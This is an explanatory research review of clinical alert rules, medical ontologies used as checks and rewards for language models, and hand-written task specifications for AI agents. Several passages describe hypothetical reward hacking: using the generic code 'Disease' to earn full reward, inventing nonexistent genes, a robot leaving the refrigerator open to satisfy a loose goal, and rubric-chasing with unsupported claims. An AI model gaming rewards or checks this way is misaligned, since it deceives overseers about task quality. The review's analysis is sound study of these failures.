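CKD ∧ pressure today > 140 ∧ earlier pressure > 140 ∧ recorded ACE allergy → losartan 50 mg

Here ∧ means "and", and "pressure" is the systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and losartan is an ARB. To get from advice to conditions, the designers had to settle questions like these:

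| The advice | What it leaves open | What the alerts used |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has CKD | Whether to rely on a doctor's diagnosis or on test results | Laboratory values |
| The patient has high blood pressure | How high, how often, and whether home readings count | Above 140 at this visit and at least once in the previous two years |
| An ACE inhibitor is reasonable | Which one, and at what dose | Lisinopril, 5 mg |
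| The patient doesn't tolerate it | Whether a cough or a high potassium level is enough, and who decides | A recorded allergy to ACE inhibitors |
| An ARB may be reasonable | How strongly to suggest it | An order for losartan, 50 mg, already ticked |
| Nothing about timing | When in the visit to raise the matter | When the doctor opens the patient's chart |
| Nothing about responsibility | Whether a specialist should decide instead | The primary care doctor |

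None of the choices in the last column is obviously wrong, but another hospital could reasonably have chosen differently. The choice for "not tolerated" is the narrowest, because it leaves out side effects that nobody recorded as an allergy and treats a missing entry as proof that the patient has no allergy. SNOMED CT's classifier would treat the missing entry as unknown, but an alert has to either show a suggestion or not appear.

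Other guidelines leave similar gaps. *Computer-interpretable guidelines*, a paper on thyroid nodules, notes that a guideline may call for a blood test and an ultrasound without specifying whether to do them together or one after the other. The choice could affect cost, because the first result might make the second test unnecessary.

### What doctors did with the alert

The alerts appeared 1,243 times during the year-long trial. Doctors overrode 742 of them (59.6%) and put off another 182 (14.6%) until the next visit. Even when they accepted a suggested order, they often didn't sign it. They signed about a third of the orders to start an ACE inhibitor or ARB, and only 12% to 14% of those to raise the dose. Every alert also offered a consultation with a kidney specialist, but no doctor signed an order for one.

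Doctors most often overrode the alert because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, and next most often because they planned to review the chart or talk to the patient. They also typed 98 comments, many of which concern questions in the table. A doctor who wrote "Does not have CKD" was disputing the laboratory definition. "Home BP excellent" concerns which readings count. "H/o hyperK" means a history of high potassium, which the allergy test would not detect. One doctor complained about getting the alert before meeting the patient, and another wrote "Pt refuses".

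The alert also seems to have caused some mistakes. Four patients apparently received an order the doctor hadn't intended, and one wrote in to ask about a drug on the list that he or she had never taken.

Yet blood pressure fell significantly more among patients whose doctors saw the alerts than among those whose doctors didn't. Doctors took an action that matched the recommendation for 49.9% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.6% in the other group. Samal and colleagues suggest that doctors influenced by the alerts placed their orders elsewhere in the record system. The rule was therefore useful as a reminder, although doctors rejected most of its specific suggestions.

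### Deciding who has the disease

Checking the first condition in the alert requires its own procedure. Before a program can suggest a treatment for CKD, it needs a rule for deciding from the record who has CKD. Researchers call this rule a phenotyping algorithm and use similar ones to select patients for studies.

SNOMED CT works well for many of these rules. Elkheder and colleagues found, using British records, that one concept and its descendants can represent most diseases. Most of the 19 exceptions they describe either were collections of different diseases, such as "enteropathic arthropathies", or depended on what a doctor had ruled out or left unsaid, as with "stroke not otherwise specified".

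But a list also has to fit its purpose. For example, the researchers had to remove diabetes in pregnancy because the older list they were trying to match left it out.

Adding more of SNOMED CT's relations can also bring in the wrong patients. When the researchers included concepts that have diabetes as their focus, they found 2,051 more patients. Of these, 1,820 came from the concept "Diabetes mellitus screening", and some of them may have tested negative.

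Phenotyping algorithms also need logic that SNOMED CT's definitions don't provide, such as a minimum number of readings within a certain period. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* reports on an English network that monitors disease through general practices. The network's researchers had defined their variables in OWL, the language in which SNOMED CT's definitions are written. They found clinical logic harder to express in OWL and decided to move to CQL, while still using SNOMED CT for the lists of codes.

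### Widely used rules and ignored alerts

Drug interaction checks are the best evidence that hand-encoded rules can become widely used. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) calls them "ubiquitous" in software that advises clinicians. An interaction rule is simpler than most guidelines because its core is a pair of drugs, which a terminology can identify.

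The benefit to patients is less clear. Holbrook and colleagues combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that the alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but found no significant reduction in the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

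Doctors also override most drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found a pooled rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

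Allergy alerts can do even worse. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023. More than half of the alerts were for opioids, which often cause itching and nausea without a true allergy. Many of these overrides were probably correct, but a doctor who sees so many needless warnings may miss an important one.

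An override therefore doesn't by itself show that the doctor or the rule was wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, which is too wide a range to tell how often doctors were right.

Doctors accept some narrower alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient's record showed earlier use of this type of painkiller, and the figures imply that they accepted 912 of 949 (96%) for everyone else. Doctors have a reason to continue such a drug if the patient has already taken one without trouble, and the alert rule seems not to have included that history.

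Alerts also stop more prescriptions when they are harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. But the 97% figure may show only that doctors had little choice, and a strict setting would make a mistaken rule more harmful.

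Quality measures avoid interrupting doctors because programs calculate them afterwards. They also have a way to handle "not tolerated". An American measure for heart failure, for example, counts how many eligible patients were prescribed an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug. If a doctor records a medical reason for not prescribing one, or the patient's refusal, the patient no longer counts against the doctor. This avoids having to list every good reason in advance, but it relies on doctors to report reasons honestly.

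### How much of the gap comes from procedures themselves?

Missing data standards probably explain most of the difficulty in sharing rules, but they explain less of the disagreement about what to do. The designers of the kidney alerts built them for their own clinics' records, so nobody had to adapt another hospital's rules, yet doctors still overrode more than half of the alerts. Better data on home readings and past side effects would have prevented some of the overrides, but it would not have settled whether to repeat a measurement before acting or what to do when a patient refused.

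Funding probably matters more for the ambitious guideline languages than for simple alerts. GLIF, PROforma and Asbru came out of research projects, and none had a group of governments paying for a shared library, as SNOMED CT does. A permanent staff might have built such a library. But drug-interaction checks are widely deployed and clinicians still override them at high rates, so money for deployment is not enough.

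Liability may be one reason interaction and allergy alerts are so broad. A company that leaves out an interaction risks blame if a patient is harmed, but it risks little by including an unnecessary warning. Hospitals may hesitate to switch warnings off for the same reason. But liability doesn't explain why a guideline leaves "not tolerated" undefined.

Procedures also need more upkeep, because the best treatment can change while the disease stays the same. Guidelines now recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, developed for diabetes, for many people with CKD. A hospital still using the kidney alerts would have to decide where the newer drugs fit, but it would not need a new code for "chronic kidney disease". Local workflows also cause errors. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that relied on diagnoses such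 as depression in the patient's problem list, rather than the reason for the current admission.

The largest part of the remaining gap seems to come from procedures themselves. A term such as "chronic kidney disease" can be useful without settling how to treat anyone, but a treatment rule has to fit the patient's history, wishes and circumstances on a particular day. Doctors supply what the rule leaves out, which is why an alert they usually override can still improve care. An agent rewarded for satisfying the kidney rule would have no incentive to depart from it. It could receive full reward for prescribing lisinopril to a patient who had once reacted dangerously to an ACE inhibitor, if nobody had recorded the reaction as an allergy.

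## Do curated ontologies work as checks and rewards for language models?

Curated ontologies can catch identifiers that a language model has made up, but so far they have worked poorly for checking whether its answer is right. In a test on protein data, a curated ontology flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

Developers use ontologies both to check language models' answers and to reward them in training. A check compares a finished answer with the ontology and flags any conflict so that the model can try again. For example, NIH describes GeneAgent, a program that summarizes what a group of genes has in common and then compares its own claims with expert-curated databases. A reward scores answers during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. A mistaken reward can do more harm than a mistaken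 check because it can affect everything the model does afterwards, rather than a single answer.

### Three questions about Dublin

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate how a check works with a small invented ontology. It states that anything with a birth date is a person, that no person is a city, and that a birthplace links a person to a place. An agent answers questions by writing queries to a database, and a program compares each query with the ontology:

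| Question | What the agent's query asks for | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag: Dublin is a city, so it can't have a birth date | Wrong answer caught |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag: the ontology doesn't list "population" | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Pass: all the types fit | Wrong answer missed |

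A check's catch rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. A developer needs to know both, because a check that flagged every answer would have a perfect catch rate.

### What a missing fact means

The birth date statement can work as a definition or as a rule, depending on how a program treats missing facts. Suppose a database gives James Joyce's birth date but doesn't record that he is a person. Under an open-world reading, the program treats the missing fact as unknown and infers that Joyce is a person. SNOMED CT's classifier reads definitions this way. Under a closed-world reading, the program treats the database as complete and reports an error, because Joyce has a birth date but isn't recorded as a person.

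An open-world reading makes a weak check because it can detect only contradictions. If an ontology doesn't state that no person is a city, a program that finds a birth date for Dublin will conclude that Dublin is a person instead of reporting an error. Researchers found no statements of that kind in SNOMED CT's 2015 release.

A closed-world reading finds more problems, but it also treats every gap in the data as an error. This would be a serious drawback with GO, where a protein may lack an annotation just because nobody has studied it. Orzechowski and his co-authors used the closed-world reading for their checks and then measured how many false alarms it caused.

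### The UniProt test

The researchers tested two Claude models and five open-weight models on 210 questions about UniProt. Each model answered each question three times, and 3,383 of the 4,410 answers contained a query that the programs could check.

The researchers compared UniProt's published, curated ontology with a data-derived schema, which lists the kinds of things each property connects in the data, counting only patterns that occur at least five times. They also had Claude Opus 5.5 write ontologies from a summary of the data. For some of these, they replaced the names in the summary with meaningless ones to make it harder for the model to recall UniProt's ontology. Each model-written ontology cost less than a dollar.

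| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt's curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived schema | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Model-written ontologies, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | About 34% |
| A language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Flag any query that returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

The 34% is calculated from the other rates. About 15.5% of the checked answers were wrong, so a batch of 1,000 would contain 155 wrong answers and 845 correct ones. The curated ontology would flag 29 of the wrong answers and 142 of the correct ones, so only 17% of its flags would fall on wrong answers, compared with 15.5% for flags placed at random. The difference of 1.6 percentage points had a 95% interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the curated ontology may have been no better than chance.

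Flags are more useful when the agent is usually wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% of a separate set of 170 human-written UniProt questions correctly, and the share of the curated ontology's flags that fell on wrong answers was 8.7 percentage points above chance. But on similar questions about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the flags identified wrong answers no better than chance.

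After each flag, the agent had one more try. The curated ontology's flags led agents to fix 28 wrong answers and change five correct ones to wrong ones. The harm was small because agents, like doctors faced with too many alerts, kept their original answer after most false alarms. The ontology's explanation of the problem may have contributed little, since replacing it with "Please re-check your answer" made no detectable difference to accuracy.

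The judge was the agent's own model, which read the question, the query, the results and the answer. It caught the most wrong answers in the table, but agents that acted on its criticisms fixed 40 answers and spoiled 83. Even when its reasons were mistaken, they may have persuaded agents more than a message about mismatched types did.

### Why the curated ontology flagged correct answers

Most false alarms came from statements missing from the ontology or stricter than the data. When the researchers checked only whether things belonged to the right classes, the false-alarm rate was 0.6% and the catch rate was 3.1%. Adding rules about which kinds of things each property may connect raised the false-alarm rate to 8.8% and the catch rate to 8.0%. Requiring the ontology to list every term in the query raised them to 16.8% and 18.9%.

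Two annotators examined 32 false alarms from UniProt and three other databases. The agent's answer was correct in all 32. The annotators agreed on the cause of 28, attributing 17 to terms the ontology didn't list and 11 to the closed-world reading.

UniProt's ontology also contradicts its own data in places. It declares one property's values to be floating-point numbers (decimals), but all 139 are integers. A biologist reading the database would hardly notice, but a program that applies the ontology literally treats this as an error.

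Matching an ontology's terms to the data can make it flag more correct answers. On a private database, the curated ontology flagged 56% to 73% of six models' correct answers, partly because the data used different names for many of the ontology's terms. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, it flagged 70% to 85%, probably because rules that had not applied to the data before now did.

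The comparison with the data-derived schema is somewhat unfair to the curated ontology. The researchers built the schema from the same data that the agents queried, so it could not flag any pattern that occurred in that data at least five times. They also used the schema to choose many of the artificial errors that they introduced into correct queries, and their main preregistered comparisons used these errors. The curated ontology flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the schema did, and caught 22.3 points fewer of the errors that swapped one type for another. For the subtler swaps, however, the difference in how many errors they caught was small and could have been due to chance.

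The study is a preprint, and its registered comparisons cover only UniProt. UniProt's ontology is a database schema, which describes the kinds of records in the database and how they connect. The 16.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often GO or SNOMED CT would flag a correct answer.

### Changes of meaning

The artificial errors included 245 that changed a query's meaning without making its types wrong. For example, a query might count rows instead of distinct proteins, so that a protein in three rows counted three times. Another might return the largest value instead of the smallest. The curated ontology, the data-derived schema and the masked model-written ontologies caught none of the 245. Flagging queries at random, at the rate the curated ontology flagged them in this test, would have caught about 45%.

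One of the unmasked model-written ontologies caught 25.7% of them. But it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries, so it probably caught them only because it flagged so many queries.

Better ontologies would not solve this problem, because the checks don't take the question as input. A query for people born in Dublin is correct for "Who was born in Dublin?" and wrong for "Who founded Dublin?" A program given only the query and the ontology must return the same verdict for both questions, so it will be wrong about one of them. The same argument would apply to GO or SNOMED CT, whatever their content.

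A judge that reads the question can tell the two cases apart. Language-model judges flagged all 41 changes of meaning they were given, but they also flagged more than a tenth of the correct queries in that test.

Real mistakes were often of this kind too. The annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of these, the agent had followed the wrong chain of links through the data, and in 13 it had used the wrong filter or scope.

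### GO as a reward in rBio

rBio is a language model that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, trained to predict the effects of switching genes down. A typical question is whether reducing the activity of the gene AARS in a line of liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of another gene, ATAD2B. Laboratories can't test every such pair, so Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025), in *rbio1*, looked for other ways to score the model's answers. They call a source of approximate scores a soft verifier.

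The model was scored in three ways. Where an experiment exists, the model gets 1 if its yes-or-no answer matches the result and 0 if it doesn't. Where none exists, a small neural network trained on other experiments can estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The third score compares what the model writes about the genes with what GO records about them, and doesn't depend on the yes-or-no answer.

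The researchers tried three ways to make the comparison. One measures overlapping words and phrases. Another counts keywords. If *K* is the set of keywords from GO and *A* is the set of words in the model's account of the genes, then:

keyword score = |*K* ∩ *A*| / |*K*|

If GO supplies five keywords and the model uses four of them, the model scores 0.8. Extra false statements don't lower this score, because the formula divides only by the number of GO's keywords.

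The third method, which the researchers used in the GO experiments they report, measures how probable the model finds GO's own text. For a statement of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), *y*₁ to *y*_T:

likelihood score = (1/*T*) × Σ log p(*y*ₖ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the next token after the earlier ones. The score is higher if the model finds GO's facts less surprising. The program adds up the scores for all the GO facts it retrieved and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The complete reward is:

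*r* = format score + mention score + 2 × verifier score

The format score rewards the required layout, and the mention score rewards using expected terms such as gene names. The model writes several answers to each question, four in these experiments, and training favours those that beat the group's average:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The published likelihood formula doesn't include the model's answer. If the code followed it exactly, all four answers would get essentially the same GO score, and the training would have almost nothing to compare. The code presumably calculates the probability of GO's text after the model's answer, but the paper doesn't specify this.

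### Did GO help?

The paper reports that rBio beat the previous best system on PerturbQA, a set of questions about such experiments in four human cell lines. But none of the models in its main results table used GO:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the language model rBio started from | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| GEARS, a specialized prediction model | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| SUMMER, the previous best, which adds retrieved knowledge to a language model's prompt | 0.80 | 0.70 |
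| rBio trained on the neural network's predictions | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| rBio trained on experiments | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of real effects that a model finds and the share of non-effects it correctly rejects, so guessing gives about 0.5. When the researchers also prompted the rBio models to reason step by step, the F1 scores rose to 0.71 and 0.79, both above SUMMER's.

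Istrate and colleagues report the GO experiments only in charts and a short discussion. The model trained on GO alone found more of the real effects than the original Qwen model did, but it also predicted more effects that didn't occur. This may be because GO mostly records what genes do and seldom what they don't do, which makes it easier to argue for a connection than against one.

Models also did better if they trained on GO first and on experiments or the neural network's predictions afterwards. Adding GO at the end made them worse. Istrate and colleagues conclude that GO is most useful early on, as broad but noisy guidance that better data can correct. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how much GO contributed.

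In Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, rBio's developers acknowledge that training on soft outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model, and they tested for this by comparing rBio with other language models. A GO reward in particular could teach a model to recite accurate facts about AARS and then guess about ATAD2B. *PertReason* (2026) describes a reward that guards against this by scoring both the final answer and each relation the model cites to support it.

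### GO annotations as an answer key

GO is a more direct source of rewards when the model's task is to predict the annotations themselves. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a model that explains what a protein probably does. Its developers refined it with reinforcement learning on proteins with experimentally established functions. *Teaching an Open Model to Do Science*, from the company Arcee AI, describes training a model on a similar task, in which it had to list GO identifiers for each of GO's three aspects. The reward combined the F1 score for each aspect with scores for how close the predicted terms were to the correct ones in GO's hierarchy and for whether the output had the required format.

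GO's gaps distort such a reward. Suppose that GO lists four functions for a protein and the model predicts five, of which three match. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

If one of the two "wrong" predictions is a real function that nobody has tested, the model is penalized for a correct prediction, and training will make it less likely to suggest that function again. Arcee AI partly allowed for this by emphasizing the aspects for which GO had evidence. But a protein with some known functions can still have others that are missing from its annotations. The problem would be much worse outside the well-studied proteins, since according to Arc Institute, under 0.1% of UniProt's more than 250 million sequences have experimental annotations.

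A model can also exploit a reward by inventing things. Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, a company's account of training a research agent, warns that an agent rewarded for novelty might earn that reward by proposing a treatment aimed at a gene that doesn't exist. A program can prevent this by looking the gene up.

### Invented SNOMED CT codes

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models invent SNOMED CT identifiers. They gave hospital discharge summaries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and asked for the code of each medical term. When the models had no list to choose from, 19% to 55% of the distinct codes a model produced did not exist in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

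The share was only 11% to 19% when every use of a code was counted, because models used common real codes repeatedly, while most invented codes appeared only a few times. Many of the invented codes were for abbreviations in blood test results, such as MCH and RDW.

In one version of the test, the researchers marked the terms in the text, so the models only had to supply the codes:

| Model | Code doesn't exist | Code exists but is wrong | Code is right | Share of errors a lookup would catch |
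|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 41% | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | 39% | 32% |

The second and last columns of figures are calculated from the study's results. Looking up each code in the edition would have caught a fifth to a third of the errors with no false alarms, since every correct code was there. On real answers, UniProt's curated ontology caught a similar share of errors but also flagged one correct answer in six. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but an existence check has the advantage of not depending on anyone's modelling choices.

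Some of the codes marked wrong were probably close to the right ones. The researchers work for emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used its software to relabel the test data. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the software did would have been marked wrong. The models also had to produce codes from memory. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Sonnet 5.5, which was used in the UniProt test.

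The errors fall into several types, and a lookup doesn't catch all of them:

| Error | Example | Does a lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | The check digit is wrong | Yes, and a program can catch it without the terminology |
| Code from another vocabulary | A code from LOINC, a system for laboratory tests | Yes |
| Retired code | 3% to 5% of each model's distinct codes | Only if the program also checks whether the concept is active |
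| Code from another organization's extension | A British code in an American record | Only if the program uses the hospital's own edition |
| Real code for the wrong thing | "Hospital admission" for a patient who "admitted that he had lost 10 lbs" | No |

The study's tables imply that at least 96% of the invented codes were malformed, nearly always because of the check digit. Its conclusion puts the figure at about one-third, which doesn't fit those tables.

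The "admission" error came from emtelligent's own software. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used to review the software's labels, rejected this one because it took the sentence into account. But it also rejected the code for vomiting in a note that the patient had "no vomiting", although the labelling rules allowed codes for symptoms that a patient didn't have. Like the judges in the UniProt test, it could consider meaning but also flagged correct work.

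The researchers nearly eliminated invented codes by having a program find five real candidates for each term and letting the model choose among them. GPT-5.2 then invented none and each Claude model invented one, but the results were still poor. When Born and colleagues measured the character-by-character overlap between each system's labels and the test data, the best of the three models scored 15%, while KIRI, a dictionary-based program trained on the same kind of notes, scored 50%.

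### What a passed check establishes

A lookup can show that an identifier exists, and a type check can show that the parts of an answer fit together, but neither can show that the agent answered the right question. That requires comparing the answer with the request, which currently takes a person, a known correct answer, or another model that may itself be wrong.

The difference matters more for rewards than for checks. "Disease" is a real SNOMED CT concept of the right type for any diagnosis. A model rewarded only for valid codes could use it for every patient and earn the full reward without telling the doctor anything useful. Similarly, a program could confirm that an email agent moved real messages into a real folder, but not that the user wanted them there.

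## How well do hand-written task specifications for agents hold up?

Hand-written task specifications are good enough to compare agents that usually fail, but they contain many errors, which matter more as agents improve. Auditors have closely examined two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). At least 16% of the items in one and 27% in the other appear faulty, although language models helped write the answers in the second.

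Developers mostly use three kinds of specification:

| Kind | Who writes it | Vocabulary | Main cost | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal goal | People without special training | Logical conditions on a fixed list of objects | Building the list and a simulator | A program that inspects the simulator |
| Expert rubric | Specialists such as doctors | Ordinary prose | Specialists' time on every task | A language model or another specialist |
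| Executable test | Programmers | Code | Programmers' time, which a software project has often already paid for | A program that runs the agent's work |

### Household chores in a logical language

In *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues present a set of 1,000 everyday activities for simulated robots, such as freezing lasagna, washing towels and clearing food from a table into the fridge. To choose them, the researchers asked 1,461 people in the United States how much they wanted a robot to do various activities. The set combines the 909 highest-scoring activities with 91 from *BEHAVIOR* (2021), an earlier set of 100.

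Of the three kinds, these specifications are the most like an ontology. Each is written in BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language), a simple logical language, and lists the objects involved, the conditions at the start and the conditions at the end. Non-programmers wrote them in a visual editor that enforced the rules for a well-formed, solvable definition.

The objects come from a shared list of 2,964 specific categories. WordNet, an English word database with is-a relations between nouns, supplied 1,538 of them, and the project had to add the other 1,426. The is-a relations save work here, as they do in SNOMED CT. For example, if a definition requires five edible fruits, the simulator can supply two apples and three bananas.

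A general category has a property only if every category below it does. Without this rule, an author could ask the robot to fill a "container" with water, and the simulator might supply a cloth bag.

A small invented definition shows how the language works, in simplified notation:

```
start:  inside(chicken_leg, refrigerator)
        not cooked(chicken_leg)
        ontop(plate, countertop)

goal:   cooked(chicken_leg)
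        ontop(chicken_leg, plate)
```

The simulator has a test for each condition:

| Condition | When it is true |
|---|---|
| cooked(chicken_leg) | The leg's highest temperature so far is at least 74°C, but below the temperature at which it burns |
| ontop(chicken_leg, plate) | The leg touches the plate, and the plate is below it and not above it |

Suppose the robot heats the leg to 74°C, lets it go cold, and then puts it on the plate. The leg still counts as cooked because the test uses the highest temperature the leg has reached. Suppose the robot has also moved the plate to the bathroom floor, left the oven on and the refrigerator open, and knocked over a chair. It still gets full marks because both goal conditions hold.

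The author could add conditions for the oven and the refrigerator door, but would also have to think of the chair. A general rule against moving anything else would be too strict, because the robot may need to move a pan to reach the oven.

Li and colleagues measure how far a robot displaces objects, but they report this separately from success. In a trash-collection activity, their most successful robot displaced objects by a total of 10.8 metres on average, while a robot that never completed the activity displaced nothing. Low displacement alone therefore doesn't show that a robot did well, and someone still has to decide which movements the task justified.

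Some vagueness is easier to handle. In the earlier set, opening a window by a crack could change it from "not open" to "open". BEHAVIOR-1K tests separately for "open" and "closed", so a window can be neither. If an author writes "not open", the software treats this as "closed", which Li and colleagues call a strong but generally safe assumption.

Five experienced reviewers rated whether each definition's objects, starting positions and goals were relevant and whether the definition was reasonable. The average scores on these four questions were between 4.88 and 4.98 out of 5. But the chicken definition might well pass, because none of the questions covered whether a bad result could also satisfy the goal. Each activity also has only one definition, so the ratings don't show how much two householders would disagree about it.

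The project had also removed activities that were hard to express or simulate. These included asking for a raise, which involves another person, and setting up a nativity scene, which requires more exact positions than BDDL can describe.

### How robots do on these activities

Robots still fail most of the activities, so gaps in the goals have had little chance to affect the results. An annual competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K scores each robot from 0 to 1 by the share of goal conditions it meets. A robot that left a raw chicken leg on a plate would therefore score 0.5.

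The 2025 winners averaged 0.26 on 50 activities (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*). In 2026 the organizers doubled the number of activities and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. That year's runners-up averaged 0.615 on the private test and fully completed 41.2% of their attempts (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*).

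The team in ninth place also let a general-purpose language model control the robot. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 on 14 activities, compared with 0.108 for their own trained controller. The comparison favours Astra because the team gave it activities on which the controller was weak. The scores are self-reported, and each attempt cost tens of dollars.

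Astra practised each activity beforehand. It had the goal definition and could save and restore the scene and check which goal conditions held after each attempt. This is a sensible way to learn a task, but it would also let an agent discover what the definition leaves out. A time limit adds a reason to exploit those omissions. For example, if the definition doesn't require the refrigerator to be closed, a robot can save time by leaving it open.

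### Lists of criteria written by experts

A rubric lists criteria for grading one answer, usually with points for each. Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice, where a good answer can take many forms. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 with contributions from 262 physicians.

Writing a rubric for every conversation takes a lot of work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. It used 41,180 criteria, of which 35,028 applied to only one conversation. About 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid.

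Suppose that a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and a physician writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +8 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature accurately | +4 |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −6 |

An answer that recommends urgent care but also suggests aspirin earns 2 of the 12 available points:

(8 − 6) / (8 + 4) ≈ 0.17

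The physician writing the rubric has to anticipate that an answer might suggest aspirin. If the answer instead suggested a dangerous herbal remedy that the rubric didn't mention, it would score 0.67.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two physicians who guessed at that rate would agree about 65% of the time:

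0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

The actual agreement of 77.5% is better than that, but not by much.

Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question was uncertain. Clearer cases could therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

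Physicians can't grade every answer, so a language model usually does. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had an F1 score of 0.709 against physicians' judgments, averaged over "met" and "not met", and *Does the Citation Matter?* reproduced this result with a score of 0.707. OpenAI found that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found a small gap on 52 cases, with its graders scoring 0.667 to 0.674 while physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

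Changing the grader can change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a grader with one that had been aligned with physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model tested. A developer who used its scores as a reward would therefore train a model to a stricter standard than the physicians'.

### When the rubric is more specific than the request

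*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric set based on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. The team divided care into six phases, such as diagnosis and treatment, and created 17,688 criteria by filling in reusable templates with details from each patient's record. Reusing templates saves some of the work of writing criteria for each patient, just as reusing SNOMED CT's attributes saves some of the work of defining each concept.

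Three experts checked the automated grading of 108 answers. The grader matched an expert's judgment 80.1% of the time on average, and the experts matched each other 84.0% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at about 69% for both comparisons, on whether an answer had correctly judged the patient's current state and whether there was enough evidence for a decision.

The researchers then reworded the request without changing the patient's record or the criteria. When they made it broader, scores for decision quality fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. For example, one model no longer recommended a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, or routine blood tests.

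A real patient could need those tests even if the doctor's request was brief, so the lower score is partly deserved. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can miss their predefined requirements without being a wrong answer to the broader question. Similarly, if a rubric for "tidy my inbox" required sorting receipts by year, an agent could lose points for not guessing a preference the user never mentioned.

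Including a checklist in the request raised decision scores slightly in 28 of the 30 models, but 28 models also made more claims that the patient's record didn't support. In one case, the model added a useful assessment of the patient's side effects but also reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed. An agent rewarded mainly for covering the items on a list could also learn to make unsupported claims.

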